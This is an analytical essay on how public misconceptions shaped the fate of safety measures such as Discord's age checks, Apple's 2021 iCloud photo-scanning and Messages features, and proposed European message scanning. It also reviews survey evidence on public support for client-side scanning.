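# How public misunderstanding of technical safety measures shapes their survival

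## What safety measures do and how they can be misunderstood

A safety measure is a technical feature that a company or government adds to a digital product to prevent harm, such as a filter, a scan, a hidden mark or an age check. Most people don't see how these features work, so they judge them from headlines, announcements and their own experience. Those judgements matter because companies have delayed, redesigned and dropped measures after public protest.

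In February 2026 the chat service Discord announced that it would move all accounts to settings suitable for teenagers, and that adults might have to prove their age to lift them. Many users concluded that everyone would need a face scan or an ID upload to keep using the service. In *Getting Global Age Assurance Right*, Discord's chief technology officer called this a failure to explain the plan, and wrote that over 90% of users would never have to verify their age. Discord postponed the worldwide launch to the second half of the year.

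A measure's survival means what happens to it after someone proposes it. The operator may keep, change, narrow, delay or withdraw it, or never release it. Discord delayed its age checks, then brought them back in September with new options. It is hard to say whether misunderstanding caused the delay, since some objectors understood the plan well enough.

### Four kinds of measure

Scanning software checks the images and messages people store or send. It either compares them with known material or estimates whether they belong to a forbidden type. For images, the comparison often uses a perceptual hash, a short code that stays nearly the same when someone resizes or lightly edits the picture. If the software flags something, the result may be a blurred picture, a human review or a report to the police. When the check runs on the user's own device, engineers call it client-side scanning.

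Watermarking software adds a statistical or visual pattern to a text, picture or sound while an AI system produces it. People don't notice the pattern, but a detector can later check a file for it. If detection needs a secret key, whoever holds the key controls who can check.

In a refusal, an AI model declines all or part of a request. Either the model or a separate filter classifies the request, sometimes together with a draft answer, as acceptable or not. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) rates the filtering of inputs and outputs as very effective against accidental harm and misuse. Some providers use a fallback instead, sending the flagged request to a different, usually less capable model. Users see a refusal immediately but may not notice a fallback unless the provider announces it.

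Age checks, also called age assurance, use an identity document, a short video of a face, a payment card or a record of account activity to produce an age or age group. An outside company often does the work. Discord, for instance, says its vendors handle the documents and images and pass back only an age signal.

### Errors and base rates

Each of these measures sorts cases into groups, and each makes mistakes. A false positive is a harmless item or person that a measure flags, and a false negative is a case it should have flagged but didn't. How much weight a flag deserves depends on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are the kind the measure looks for.

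Suppose a factory X-rays 100,000 jars of jam for broken glass, and 100 contain glass while 99,900 are clean. The machine catches 99% of the bad jars and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones, so it flags 99 bad jars and 999 clean ones. Workers who open the 1,098 flagged jars find glass in about 9% of them. An engineer can truthfully tell these workers that the machine wrongly flags only 1% of clean jars, even though ten in eleven of the flags they check are false alarms.

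Now suppose that a bad delivery raises the base rate to one jar in ten. The same machine flags 9,900 bad jars and 900 clean ones, and about 92% of its flags are right. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of real cases that the measure catches and *f* the share of harmless cases that it flags, the fraction of flags that are correct is

*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

When *b* is very small, even a low *f* produces more false alarms than true ones.

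A second check can remove most of the false alarms if it fails for different reasons than the first. An independent test of the same quality, run on the 1,098 flagged jars, would flag 98 bad jars and about 10 clean ones. If both machines mistake air bubbles for glass, most of the false alarms will remain. The factory could also make the first machine less sensitive so that it flags fewer clean jars, but more glass would then reach customers.

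Errors can undermine a safety measure even when everyone understands it. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a review of research on AI safety for young people, warns that repeated false alarms may lead people to stop trusting or using a safeguard.

### Five kinds of misconception

A misconception is a belief about a safety measure that contradicts the measure's documented design. It can be about what the measure examines, where the data goes, whom the measure affects, how often it makes errors, or what it is for.

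A user who hears that software will estimate ages from "patterns of user behavior" may well assume that it reads private messages. Discord (2026) says that its age model does not use message content, and that its separate filters for sexual and violent media apply to images and videos but not to text or calls. Loose vocabulary makes such misunderstandings more likely. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) reviews 49 policy documents from the United States and the European Union, 43 of them bills or laws. In some, "watermarking" meant only invisible patterns. Others also included visible marks or metadata (descriptive information attached to a file), and still others included any way of tracing where content came from, so two legislators could agree on watermarking but have different technologies in mind.

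Beliefs about where data goes are often hard to classify as right or wrong, because one measure may handle different kinds of data differently. Under Discord's published plan, a video selfie would stay on the user's phone, while an identity document would go to an outside vendor. Someone who expected both to leave the phone was right only about the document.

The belief that spread among Discord's users in February was about whom the measure affects. A summary can create such a belief by leaving out very little. PinkNews' *Discord users must complete face or ID scan this month* (2026) correctly said that users who declined would face content restrictions, but its headline and opening lines left out the automatic age estimate that would spare most adults the scan.

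People can overestimate or underestimate error rates. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) records fears that facial age estimation will let children through and fears that it will shut out adults. Both errors happen, and Discord tells users that a small percentage of accounts will be placed in the wrong age group. Neither fear is therefore a misconception in itself, but people who hold it may badly misjudge how often the error occurs. The jam factory example shows how two people can start from honest figures and reach very different estimates.

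Mistakes about what a measure is for can make it more popular than it deserves to be. *A World Full of Privacy and Security (Mis)conceptions* (Herbert, Becker et al., 2022) cites earlier American research on virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a person's browsing from their internet provider. More than half of the users in that research thought VPNs also kept hackers out of their devices. Correcting this belief would presumably reduce support for VPNs somewhat.

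Suspecting a company's motives is different from misunderstanding what a safety measure does. One person interviewed for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), a study of AI companion platforms, argued that when companies retire old models, talk of safety could be a cover for saving money. No design document could disprove that suspicion, so it is better classed as distrust of the operator.

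Being unsure is different from being wrong. Scholars of public opinion mostly reserve "misperception" for a false belief held with confidence, and they call the lack of a correct belief ignorance, as *Understanding factual belief polarization* explains. Herbert and colleagues asked 12,351 people in 12 countries whether they agreed with statements about encryption, passwords, malware and similar subjects. On a scale from 1 (full disagreement with the misconceptions) to 5 (full agreement), the national averages for each topic ran from about 2.4 to 3.5, which the researchers read as widespread uncertainty. That reading is plausible, but a person who firmly believes one false statement and firmly rejects another would also average out near the middle. There were also clear exceptions. In 11 of the 12 countries, the average respondent agreed that changing passwords regularly is important for security,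 advice that experts gave for years and now discourage.

Uncertainty can contribute to a protest, just as mistaken beliefs can. A user who does not know whether a company will demand an ID has some reason to prepare for the worst.

### Informed objection and distrust

An informed objector describes the measure correctly but rejects it for its risks, its costs or the precedent it sets. For example, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), an American digital-rights group, told readers in its response to Discord that the company might sort most adults automatically, that face scans were to stay on users' devices and that Discord had promised to delete IDs. EFF still opposed the plan, for reasons that a clearer announcement would not have answered. It argued that identity data tends to leak, that facial estimation is less reliable for people of color, trans and nonbinary people and people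 with disabilities, and that those who depend on a pseudonym will speak less freely or leave.

Real arguments seldom fit a single category, though. EFF also accused Discord of requiring age verification "for all users", which is accurate only if the automatic estimate counts as verification. An objection may be narrower than it first sounds. In *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, the interviewee who suspected cost-cutting was in favor of age restrictions. They opposed OpenAI's planned use of a particular vendor, Persona, and thought that attaching names and birth dates to accounts needlessly invaded privacy.

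Distrust of the operator is doubt that the company will do what its documents promise. It can be reasonable even in someone who misunderstands the design. Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) reported that an intruder had compromised an outside contractor and that about 70,000 users might have had photos of their government IDs exposed. The contractor had used those photos to review appeals about age. Huamani reported for the Associated Press that many of the people who objected in February pointed to this breach. Someone who remembered the breach had good reason to worry, even if they wrongly thought that every user must upload an ID. Correcting that belief would not remove the worry, though the person might learn that it concerned other people's documents.

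### When misunderstanding changes an outcome

The claim that misunderstanding stalled or defeated a measure is causal. It holds only if the belief was false and widespread, correcting it would have reduced opposition, and the decision-maker responded to it.

Whether a belief about a safety measure is false depends on the place and date as well as on the measure's design. Discord said that laws in countries such as the United Kingdom and Australia did not let it rely on its automatic age estimate, so any adult there who wanted age-restricted content had to go through a vendor's check. A British user who expected a check was therefore much closer to the truth than an American one. An operator's documents can also be incomplete, so anyone who judges beliefs against them has to ask whether they were right. Discord stated in its February announcement that video selfies never leave the device,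 but it later disclosed a limited British test in January with Persona, whose facial estimation did not meet Discord's new rule that everything must happen on the device.

Loud protest is weak evidence that a belief is widespread. In *Correcting misperceptions of gun policy support can foster intergroup cooperation*, a study of American gun policy, some participants were told that people overestimate how controversial certain laws are because a vocal minority dominates the discussion. The paper cites earlier research for this explanation. Attitude polls are not enough to establish what people believe either, because a person can dislike face scans while knowing exactly how they work. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* reports a 2024 Australian survey in which about 38% of adults were comfortable proving their age with a face scan or voice print, compared with two-thirds with an official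 ID card. To measure a misconception, researchers have to ask about the belief itself. For February 2026, the main evidence is a post giving Discord's own interpretation of the reaction. A company facing criticism has an interest in finding confusion, though Discord also acknowledged in the post that many users wanted no age checks at all.

No one can observe whether a correction that was never made would have reduced opposition, so experiments are the best substitute. *Factual knowledge can reduce attitude polarization* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,011 participants were randomly assigned to receive or not receive a large set of facts on both sides of the gun control debate, with a small incentive to learn them. Those who learned more moved toward moderate positions, and the effect was still visible a month later. This is encouraging, but few users are paid to study a company's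 help pages. Moderation also works in both directions, so accurate information may weaken support for a measure as well as opposition to it.

Finally, the decision-maker must have acted because of the mistaken belief. This is hard to judge from Discord's promises in February. The company promised a technical explanation of its age estimates, which would help people who had misunderstood them. But it also promised more ways to verify, including credit cards, which mainly serve people who understood the choice between a face scan and an ID and wanted neither. Privacy International's *Discord pushes back age verification after security risks revealed* offers a rival explanation, tying the delay to security researchers' discovery that some of Persona's code was exposed on the open internet. Discord says it had already tested Persona and decided not to continue with it.

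## Apple's photo scanning and the confusion between two features

On 5 August 2021 Apple announced software that would search for known images of child sexual abuse among the photos that Americans stored in iCloud, its online storage service. In the same document it announced a tool that would warn children about nude pictures in its Messages app. Many people confused the two. Apple postponed both within a month. It later released a revised Messages tool but never released the photo system. The two features allow a rough comparison, since the same confusion surrounded both and only one survived.

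For years, other companies had used their own servers to compare uploads with known abuse images, with little public protest. Apple instead proposed client-side scanning, in which the comparison starts on the customer's phone or computer.

### How the photo system worked

The system covered only photos being uploaded to iCloud Photos. About a week after the announcement, Apple (2021) wrote in a security review that the software would not hash any images if a user had iCloud Photos switched off. The steps below come from that review and from Apple's initial summary, *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021).

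Apple would first build a database of perceptual hashes of known abuse images. The hashes would come from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of such images in the United States, and from at least one organization under a different government. Apple would keep only the hashes that appeared on both lists, encrypt them, and ship the same set to every device as part of the operating system.

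Before uploading a photo to iCloud, the phone would compute its hash, a number derived from the image, with an algorithm called NeuralHash. A cropped, resized or black-and-white copy was supposed to get exactly the same number as the original. Caudill (2021) noted that PhotoDNA, Microsoft's older tool, gives altered copies similar numbers rather than identical ones, and that identical numbers are easier to match under encryption. NeuralHash could only establish whether two files were versions of the same picture, not whether a picture showed nudity or abuse, so a parent's new photo of a child in the bath would match nothing except by accident.

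The phone would then compare the hash with the database in a way that hid the result from the phone's owner. Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues (2021), in *The Apple PSI System*, set out the method, a version of private set intersection, which lets two parties find the items their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. In outline, Apple picks a secret number α and a public point *G* on an elliptic curve, and publishes *L* = α*G*. It converts each hash *x* in the database to a curve point *H*(*x*), and stores the disguised point α*H*(*x*) in a table on every phone. For a photo with hash *y*, the phone takes the table entry *P* from the place where *y* would be, picks two random numbers β and γ, and computes

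*Q* = β*H*(*y*) + γ*G* and *S* = β*P* + γ*L*.

The phone makes an encryption key from *S*, uses it to lock a small package that Apple called a safety voucher, and uploads the voucher with *Q* and the photo. If *y* is in the database, *P* = α*H*(*y*), so *S* = α*Q*. Apple knows α and can therefore compute α*Q* and unlock the voucher. If *y* is not in the database, *S* is a random point unrelated to α*Q*, and Apple cannot recover the key. Since the phone never holds α, its owner cannot find out which photos matched.

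Apple still could not view a photo after a single match. Each voucher had a second layer of encryption, and each matching voucher contained one share of the key to that layer. Apple gave the example of a secret split into a thousand shares, which any ten shares can rebuild but fewer than ten reveal nothing about. For the photo system, it planned to start with a threshold of 30 matches. Phones would also send some dummy matches so that Apple could not count the real ones in an account below the threshold.

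Once an account's matches exceeded the threshold, Apple could open the matching vouchers and see a low-resolution copy of each picture. Its servers would check those copies with a different perceptual hash. An employee would then look at them and, if they showed abuse, disable the account and report it to NCMEC, which works with the police. The user could appeal. Photos that did not match would stay unreadable to this system.

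### The arithmetic of thirty matches

Apple tested NeuralHash on 100 million photos that were not abuse images and found three false matches. A separate test on about 500,000 pornographic pictures of adults produced none. To be safe, Apple assumed the real rate would be as high as one false match per million photos, about 33 times the rate in the first test. Apple described this margin as two orders of magnitude, though it is closer to one and a half.

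Take someone with 100,000 photos. At one in a million, the expected number of false matches is 100,000 × 0.000001 = 0.1. If the errors are independent, the number of false matches roughly follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of at least one is 1 − *e*^(−0.1), or about 9.5%. A system that acted on single matches would therefore wrongly flag almost one in ten people with libraries of that size. The chance of 30 or more is approximately

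*e*^(−0.1) × 0.1³⁰ / 30! ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁶³,

or about 3 in 10⁶³.

Apple's own claim was much more modest. It promised that the chance of wrongly flagging a given account would be below one in a trillion, which its first summary gave as a yearly rate. The gap arises partly because Apple assumed that every library was larger than the largest real one. At one false match per million photos, a library would need around six million photos for the chance of 30 false matches to reach one in a trillion. For a library of 100,000, a threshold of eight matches would have met the promise. Even if nobody checked the pictures, a rate of one in a trillion per year across a billion accounts would mean about one innocent person flagged by chance every thousand years.

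All these numbers depend on the errors being independent, but photo libraries are full of near-duplicates. As Bhowmick and colleagues note, two photos can have the same hash, and the threshold counts photos rather than distinct hashes. If the 100,000 photos consisted of 2,500 scenes, each shot 40 times, and all 40 shots of a scene always had the same hash, one falsely matched scene would be enough to cross the threshold. The chance of that would be about 2,500 in a million, or 1 in 400. The expected number of false matches would still be 0.1, but they would come 40 at a time. The owner's protection would then depend on the second hash and the reviewer. This is an extreme case, because real bursts of photos would not share a hash so reliably, but it shows that most of the 63 zeros come from the assumption of independence.

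People can also make collisions on purpose, and then probability offers no protection. An early version of NeuralHash was already present in iOS 14, and outsiders extracted it in August 2021. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) reports that within 48 hours of the algorithm's publication, anonymous programmers had altered pictures to match the hashes of other pictures they chose, and had released a toolkit for making more. Someone who knew the hashes of real abuse images could in principle send a victim 30 harmless-looking files with matching hashes and hope that the victim saved them to iCloud. Apple planned to guard against this by keeping the second hash secret on its servers, where an attacker could not practice against it, and by relying on the reviewer to see that the pictures were harmless.

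Outsiders also found two pairs of natural collisions among the 14 million pictures in ImageNet, a database for computer-vision research. They counted collisions between any two pictures, and 14 million pictures form almost 100 trillion pairs. Apple's test, which found three errors in 100 million, counted only collisions with the abuse database, so the two results aren't directly comparable, even though the ImageNet one sounds much worse.

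### The Messages feature

The Messages tool used a different technique and notified different people. It would apply only to children's accounts in a family group, and only if a parent switched it on. A machine-learning classifier on the child's device would judge whether a picture the child was receiving or sending was sexually explicit. If so, the app would blur it and ask twice whether the child wanted to go ahead. Parents of a child under 13 could choose to be alerted if the child continued past both warnings. Apple and the police would receive nothing, and the alert to parents would not include the picture, though a parent could find it on the child's device.

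| | Photo matching | Messages warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Whose pictures | Those of anyone in the US using iCloud Photos | Those of children whose parents had opted in |
| What counted as a hit | A copy of a known abuse image | Any picture that looked sexually explicit |
| Method | Perceptual hash and database | Machine-learning classifier |
| Who would be told | Apple after about 30 matches, then NCMEC | The child, and sometimes a parent of a child under 13 |
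| Result of an error | If errors passed the threshold and the second hash, an Apple employee would see harmless photos | A needless warning, and perhaps a needless alert to parents |

A classifier estimates what each new picture shows, so mistakes like the bath photo were quite possible. Apple published a measured error rate for NeuralHash but none for the classifier. For the classifier, Apple relied on errors having mild consequences, since a child would see a warning and then an innocent picture.

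### How the two features merged

Apple presented both tools as child protection measures, alongside a change to searches with its assistant Siri. Both tools ran on the device and dealt with sexual pictures. A hurried reader could easily combine the classifier from one with the report to the authorities from the other and conclude that Apple would examine everyone's pictures for nudity and report parents to the police.

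Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, tried to clear up this confusion in a *Wall Street Journal* interview on 13 August. MacRumors' *Craig Federighi Acknowledges Confusion Around Apple Child Safety Features* quotes his admission that introducing the features together was "a recipe for this kind of confusion". He said people had connected the two and become frightened about their messages. He also explained that the photo system would not look for pictures of "your child in the bathtub". iMore's *Apple Child Safety & CSAM Detection* complained that people on all sides kept getting the basic technology wrong.

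Federighi's corrections were not entirely accurate either. He said that nothing was happening with people's messages, which was true for adults, but in families that opted in, software would check the pictures in children's messages. He also rejected "Apple is scanning my phone for images" and said that Apple was finding illegal images stored in iCloud. Galaxus, a Swiss retailer that also publishes technology journalism, replied that the comparison did take place on the phone, before the upload. Apple's own first summary supports Galaxus's account, since it presented "on-device matching" as an advantage over scanning in the cloud. Federighi was telling users that they had misunderstood, both those who wrongly thought that Apple would check every photo on the phone and those who had correctly read that it would check iCloud photos there.

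Specialists also made mistakes. Abelson and colleagues describe the Messages tool correctly in one footnote and add that Apple's simultaneous announcements may have confused the debate. In another footnote, they write that "Apple's system" scans all the iMessage communications of children in a family plan, omitting that parents had to opt in and that the tool checked only pictures. New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple’s Concerning Privacy Changes* warned that LGBTQ+ teenagers' messages about gender or sexuality would set off the alerts more often, but text alone could not set them off because the classifier examined only images. The warning still pointed to a real danger, since an alert could reveal a young child's sexuality to a hostile parent.

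Some people who seemed confused had too little information. The first summary mentioned a threshold without giving the number, and it did not require that a hash come from organizations in two countries. ITPro's *Apple shifts stance on CSAM scanning following widespread criticism* treats the two-country rule and the published threshold as concessions that Apple made under pressure. A critic who had analyzed the cryptography wrote in Open Privacy's *Revisiting First Impressions* that the later review answered several of her questions. Before that review appeared, people who feared that one unlucky match could trigger a report had to guess because they did not have the number.

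It is hard to say how common the mix-up was. Federighi's word is decent evidence that it was widespread, but he had the same interest in finding confusion as Discord did later. The top-rated comment under MacRumors' report objected that Apple was ignoring "a large subset of people with clear understanding coupled with dissent". None of the six top comments mixed up the two features, and one correctly pointed out that offenders could stop using iCloud Photos. But the commenters were Apple enthusiasts who had just read an explanation, so they hardly represent the public.

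### What the informed critics objected to

*Bugs in our Pockets* is the most thorough of the informed objections. Its 14 authors are computer security and cryptography specialists, including Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, who helped invent the encryption methods the internet relies on. The paper describes the threshold, the second hash and the human review, and credits Apple with employing top talent and publishing its design. Few critics found fault with the mathematical proofs behind the system. The paper still rejects the plan, for reasons that apply to nearly any client-side scanning.

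Their argument starts with where the software runs. A company that scans its own servers can examine only what customers upload. Once a scanner is on the phone, a small update could make it scan files that the owner never meant to share. Apple had limited scanning to iCloud uploads, but Apple or a government could reverse that choice. Federighi considered the location a strength, because independent researchers could inspect the code on a phone and would notice if Apple widened the search. Both arguments are sound within limits. Inspection can reveal a change, but it cannot stop one that a law requires, and attackers can inspect the code too, as the NeuralHash toolkit demonstrated.

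Much of the dispute was therefore about how far Apple could resist a government. Apple said it would refuse any request to add other kinds of image. It also pointed out that all users worldwide would get the same database, and that a secretly added image would achieve nothing unless someone also coerced the reviewers into reporting it. Abelson and colleagues answered that Apple had moved its Chinese customers' iCloud data to centers under a state-owned company's control, and had removed a Russian opposition voting app from its store in Russia. They also cited Green Dam, a filter that China ordered for new computers in 2009. Its makers advertised it as protection from pornography, but it also searched for phrases such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned religious movement.

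These examples show that Apple yields to some governments in some matters, but they do not prove that it would have rewritten its scanner for one. Judging that danger required a prediction about politics, so a user could fully understand the protocol and still find the danger either alarming or remote.

Critics also overstated their case when they complained that nobody could audit the database. Apple planned to publish a code that would change if anyone altered the database, and to let an outside auditor confirm that it contained only hashes that both child-safety organizations had supplied. But the auditor would not check what the original pictures showed. Possessing those pictures is a crime almost everywhere, so outsiders would have to trust the organizations that compiled the lists. Abelson and colleagues doubted that requiring hashes from two countries was enough of a safeguard, and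 asked what Apple would do if Russia and Belarus submitted the same hashes.

Their technical criticism also raised the opposite concern to false accusation, that offenders could evade the scanner. In a study from shortly before Apple's announcement, researchers disguised 99.9% of their test images from perceptual hashes with changes that a viewer would hardly notice. Offenders could do the same, or turn off iCloud Photos. If they did, the scanner would mostly examine innocent people and catch only careless offenders. The paper leaves open how many offenders are careless, and it criticizes the authorities for not publishing proper statistics on how many existing reports lead to prosecutions.

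A better announcement would have answered few of these points. Apple could have explained which photos the system covered and how many matches it needed, but it couldn't have predicted what a future government would demand.

### Delay, redesign and withdrawal

On 3 September 2021 Apple postponed all the features, citing feedback from customers, advocacy groups, researchers and others. It said it wanted some months to gather more feedback and make improvements. That statement is consistent with almost any explanation for the delay. Abelson and colleagues connect the delay with the attacks on NeuralHash, and praise Apple for postponing.

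Apple released the Messages tool in December 2021 with iOS 15.2. It had removed the automatic alerts to parents, so a child who received a nude picture could choose whether to tell an adult. This change addressed an objection to the real design, that it could expose children to hostile parents. It had nothing to do with the mistaken belief that Apple was reading everyone's messages. Apple later extended the warnings to adults who want them. *CSAM-Streit* (Nicolas, July 2026) described the lasting result to German readers: Apple warns about nude pictures but does not check what people keep in iCloud.

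Apple dropped the photo-scanning system in December 2022. It told *Wired* that companies could protect children without combing through personal data, and it introduced optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud Photos, which prevents Apple from viewing the photos of users who turn it on.

Apple gave a fuller explanation in August 2023, after a child-safety group called the Heat Initiative demanded that it scan iCloud after all. Erik Neuenschwander, then Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, replied that scanning everyone's private iCloud data would give data thieves new weaknesses to exploit, and that searching for one kind of content would make bulk surveillance possible and invite demands to search other encrypted services. Critics had made these arguments in 2021, when Apple tried to rebut them and said it would refuse to expand the system.

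Informed objection probably did more to defeat the photo system than confusion between the two features. Apple corrected the main misunderstandings within about ten days, yet the opposition continued. The confusion harmed the reputation of both features, but Apple was still able to release the Messages tool after addressing a specific complaint.

There are reasons to doubt this, though. Corrections rarely reach everyone who heard the original story, so some of the continuing anger may have come from people who still had the wrong idea. Less was also at stake with the Messages tool, since it never sent anyone's pictures to Apple. And Neuenschwander was writing to a group that wanted more scanning, so he had good reason to give principled grounds and leave out an embarrassing launch. Goldman (2026), in *Apple Defeats Liability for Not Scanning iCloud Items for CSAM*, suggests a more mundane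 cause, which is that NeuralHash was apparently not as good as PhotoDNA. Confusion may well have made the protest louder and the delay quicker, but it is much harder to argue that a clearer launch would have saved the system.

### Lawsuits over the missing scan

Goldman, an American law professor, also thinks the episode left Apple worse off than if it had never announced anything. In his view, Apple's maneuvers confused the public and showed governments and victims that the company had been willing to intervene, which guaranteed that some would press it to do so.

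Two survivors of child abuse, known in court as Amy and Jessica, brought a proposed class action against Apple in federal court in California. Law360's *Amy et al v. Apple Inc* (2024) dates the case to 7 December 2024. They said that images of their abuse still circulated through iCloud and that Apple had knowingly declined to use the available tools. 9to5Mac reported that the complaint cited Apple's decision to abandon NeuralHash.

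Judge Noël Wise dismissed the case on 13 July 2026 and barred the plaintiffs from filing it again. She accepted Apple's defense under Section 230, the American law that shields online services from liability for what their users post. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (2026), she wrote that no existing law requires companies to look for such images, and that lawmakers rather than courts should fix the problem. The plaintiffs' lawyer said they were considering their options.

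West Virginia is trying a different route, a consumer-protection suit that its attorney general filed in February 2026 (Sellers, 2026, *A West Virginia lawsuit against Apple will remain in West Virginia courts*). The state alleges that Apple's business practices and design decisions shield abuse images from detection. It won a procedural victory in July, when the case returned from federal to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *W.Va. CSAM suit against Apple remanded back to state court*).

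## What the public knows when it supports or opposes message scanning

Apple heard mostly from people who felt strongly enough to protest. When researchers survey a cross-section of the public, a majority often supports searching for child abuse images. Supporters can misunderstand a scanner as easily as opponents can. For example, supporters who assume that it almost never flags an innocent person might change their minds if they saw accurate error rates. Most surveys of scanning measure only approval, so they can't show how common such misunderstandings are.

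### Questions that favor one side

In 2021 ECPAT, an organization that fights the sexual exploitation of children, surveyed representative samples in eight European countries. *Attitudes towards Client-Side Scanning for CSAM, Terrorism, Drug Trafficking, Drug Use* (Geierhaas, Otto and colleagues, 2023) reports that 68% of ECPAT's respondents would support laws against child sexual abuse material (CSAM) online even if it meant giving up some of their own privacy. Among the Germans, 65% supported scanning on social media, including their own private messages. But when ECPAT asked Germans whether detection or privacy mattered more, only 36% chose detection, and 35% considered them equally important.

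Geierhaas and colleagues object that ECPAT made people choose between catching abusers and an unspecified loss of privacy. One respondent might have pictured a computer silently comparing files with a list, and another a stranger reading the messages they send their partner. The researchers also worried that many respondents knew little about the possible harms. These are good reasons not to treat the 68% as informed consent, but they don't prove that better-informed people would have answered differently.

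A newer survey of four Nordic countries by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an American policy group, points toward the opposite conclusion. Support for scanning and for government access to encrypted data fell once the questions explained the tradeoffs, and most respondents put protecting their data and devices ahead of detecting harmful content. The center concludes that support seems to rest on unrealistic assumptions about how well scanning works, which would mean that a misconception is helping the measure win support.

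However, the wording probably led respondents. The center, which campaigns against broad scanning mandates, names no outside sponsor for the survey. The survey presented a tradeoff that holds only if scanning requires weakening encryption. That is wrong for ordinary webmail, where the provider can already read messages on its own servers. It is disputed for client-side scanning, which leaves the encryption intact but examines the message before encrypting it. Someone who hears that all scanning weakens encryption may therefore replace one mistaken belief with another. The center's summary also gives no percentages, so the fall in support could be small or large.

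### An experiment in Germany

Geierhaas and colleagues dealt with the wording problem by randomly varying what people read. They recruited 1,062 German adults from an online panel, balanced by age, gender and federal state, though few were over 80. Everyone read that software can search devices such as phones and laptops for files connected with crimes and inform the police. Of these, 346 read nothing more. Another 351 also read supporters' claim that the technology could solve or prevent serious crimes such as child abuse and terrorism. The other 365 also read critics' warnings that it was mass surveillance, that governments could widen its targets, and that errors could get innocent people interrogated and their accounts blocked.

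Participants then judged six of eight scenarios. The scenarios varied in whether pre-installed software searched images or text messages, whether it searched the person's device or their cloud storage, and whether the police or a private company such as Apple or Google investigated any suspicion. Participants rated the search in each scenario on a five-point scale for each of five crimes.

On average, 49.7% of answers approved of the search and 35.3% disapproved. Approval was 65.2% for child abuse, 61.2% for terrorism, 50.7% for drug trafficking, 38.0% for tax evasion and 33.3% for drug use.

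The researchers reported each effect as an odds ratio, which is the number by which a change in the scenario multiplies the odds of approval. Those odds are the chance that a person approves divided by the chance that they don't. The last column below converts each ratio into the probability of approval for someone who had an even chance of approving before the change.

| Change in the scenario | Odds ratio | New chance of approval, starting from 50% |
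|---|---|---|
| From cloud storage to the person's device | 1.06 | 51% |
| From images to text messages | 1.14 | 53% |
| From a private company to the police | 1.87 | 65% |
| From drug use to tax evasion | 1.42 | 59% |
| From drug use to drug trafficking | 3.14 | 76% |
| From drug use to terrorism | 7.86 | 89% |
| From drug use to child abuse | 11.57 | 92% |

These are effects on a person who wavers, so they look larger than the differences between the overall percentages. Many participants did not waver. Eighty approved of every search and 114 disapproved of every one. Most of the 114 gave sensible reasons when asked.

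Where the search took place hardly mattered to the public, although it was central to the experts' case against Apple. The researchers had expected people to prefer cloud scanning, but the difference was tiny and favored scanning on the phone. Everyone saw at least two scenarios of each kind and so could notice the contrast, but the scenarios did not mention why specialists care about it, which is that people can usually turn off cloud storage but cannot so easily avoid software built into their phones. Some participants may have understood this and not minded, while others may never have thought of it.

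People were slightly more willing to accept searches of their texts than of their photos, even though text is harder to search accurately. Geierhaas and colleagues cite the security researcher Ross Anderson's argument that software makes many errors when it looks for grooming (an adult's attempts to win a child's trust for sexual abuse) in messages. People may have overestimated the software, or they may just have considered their photos more private than their texts.

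What people read beforehand made little difference. Approval was 51% among people who read only the neutral description, 50% after the supporters' claims and 48% after the critics' warnings. The correlation between the type of information and approval was −0.037, which could easily have arisen by chance (*p* = 0.23). An earlier version of the survey, with 1,014 people and milder texts, found no effect either.

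This is evidence that support would not collapse if people heard the objections. It is weaker evidence about misconceptions. The warnings were brief, came from unnamed "critics" and gave no error rates. Groups of about 350 are also too small to rule out a drop of several percentage points. The researchers also did not test what participants believed about scanning before or after reading the texts.

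Of the 848 people who approved of at least one search, 54.6% were worried or somewhat worried about misuse, and only about 18% leaned toward having no such worry. Participants who reported computer skills were only marginally less supportive than the rest (a correlation of −0.088). Approval correlated somewhat more strongly with trust in the kind of institution that handled the data in a given scenario (0.155 for the government, 0.185 for law enforcement and 0.262 for private companies). In their conference poster, Geierhaas and colleagues conclude that support does not come solely from ignorance of the risks. That seems right, and it means that a supporter can recognize the same danger as an informed objector but weigh it differently.

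### Specialists with different pictures

Specialists do not agree on what client-side scanning is, which makes public ignorance of it easier to forgive. For *Mental Models, Expectations and Implications of Client-Side Scanning* (2024), Bhardwaj, Guthoff and colleagues interviewed 28 experts from child protection, law enforcement, data protection and universities. They asked each to explain the technology as if to a good friend, and then to draw how it works.

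The experts' accounts varied greatly in breadth and depth, depending on their technical knowledge. They differed on what the software would look for, how intrusive it would be, and whether it would have to give a definite answer. Bhardwaj and colleagues call client-side scanning a "vaguely defined meta concept". In the broadest sense, the term includes antivirus programs and spell checkers, which also examine files on a person's own device. In the debate about child abuse, it may mean either hash matching or a machine-learning classifier. Experts can therefore honestly describe false positives as rare or as a serious problem, depending on whether they have hash matching or a classifier in mind.

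Many of the experts considered client-side scanning viable mainly because they saw no good alternative. This is another way support can be informed but reluctant.

Published research also contains slips. Geierhaas and colleagues write that Apple's software would hash all images saved on a device, but it would have hashed only photos being uploaded to iCloud. Bhardwaj and colleagues write that a temporary European law "asked" companies to scan, but the law only permitted them to.

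### What "chat control" would require

Opponents use the name "chat control" for a regulation on child sexual abuse that the European Commission proposed in May 2022. Journalists and campaigners also use it for a temporary law from 2021, which makes an exception to European rules on confidential communications so that messaging and webmail companies can voluntarily search for abuse material. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026), an article on the German digital-rights site netzpolitik.org, lists Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo as the companies that do so. So someone who says that "chat control" is already happening and someone who says that it is only a proposal may both be right.

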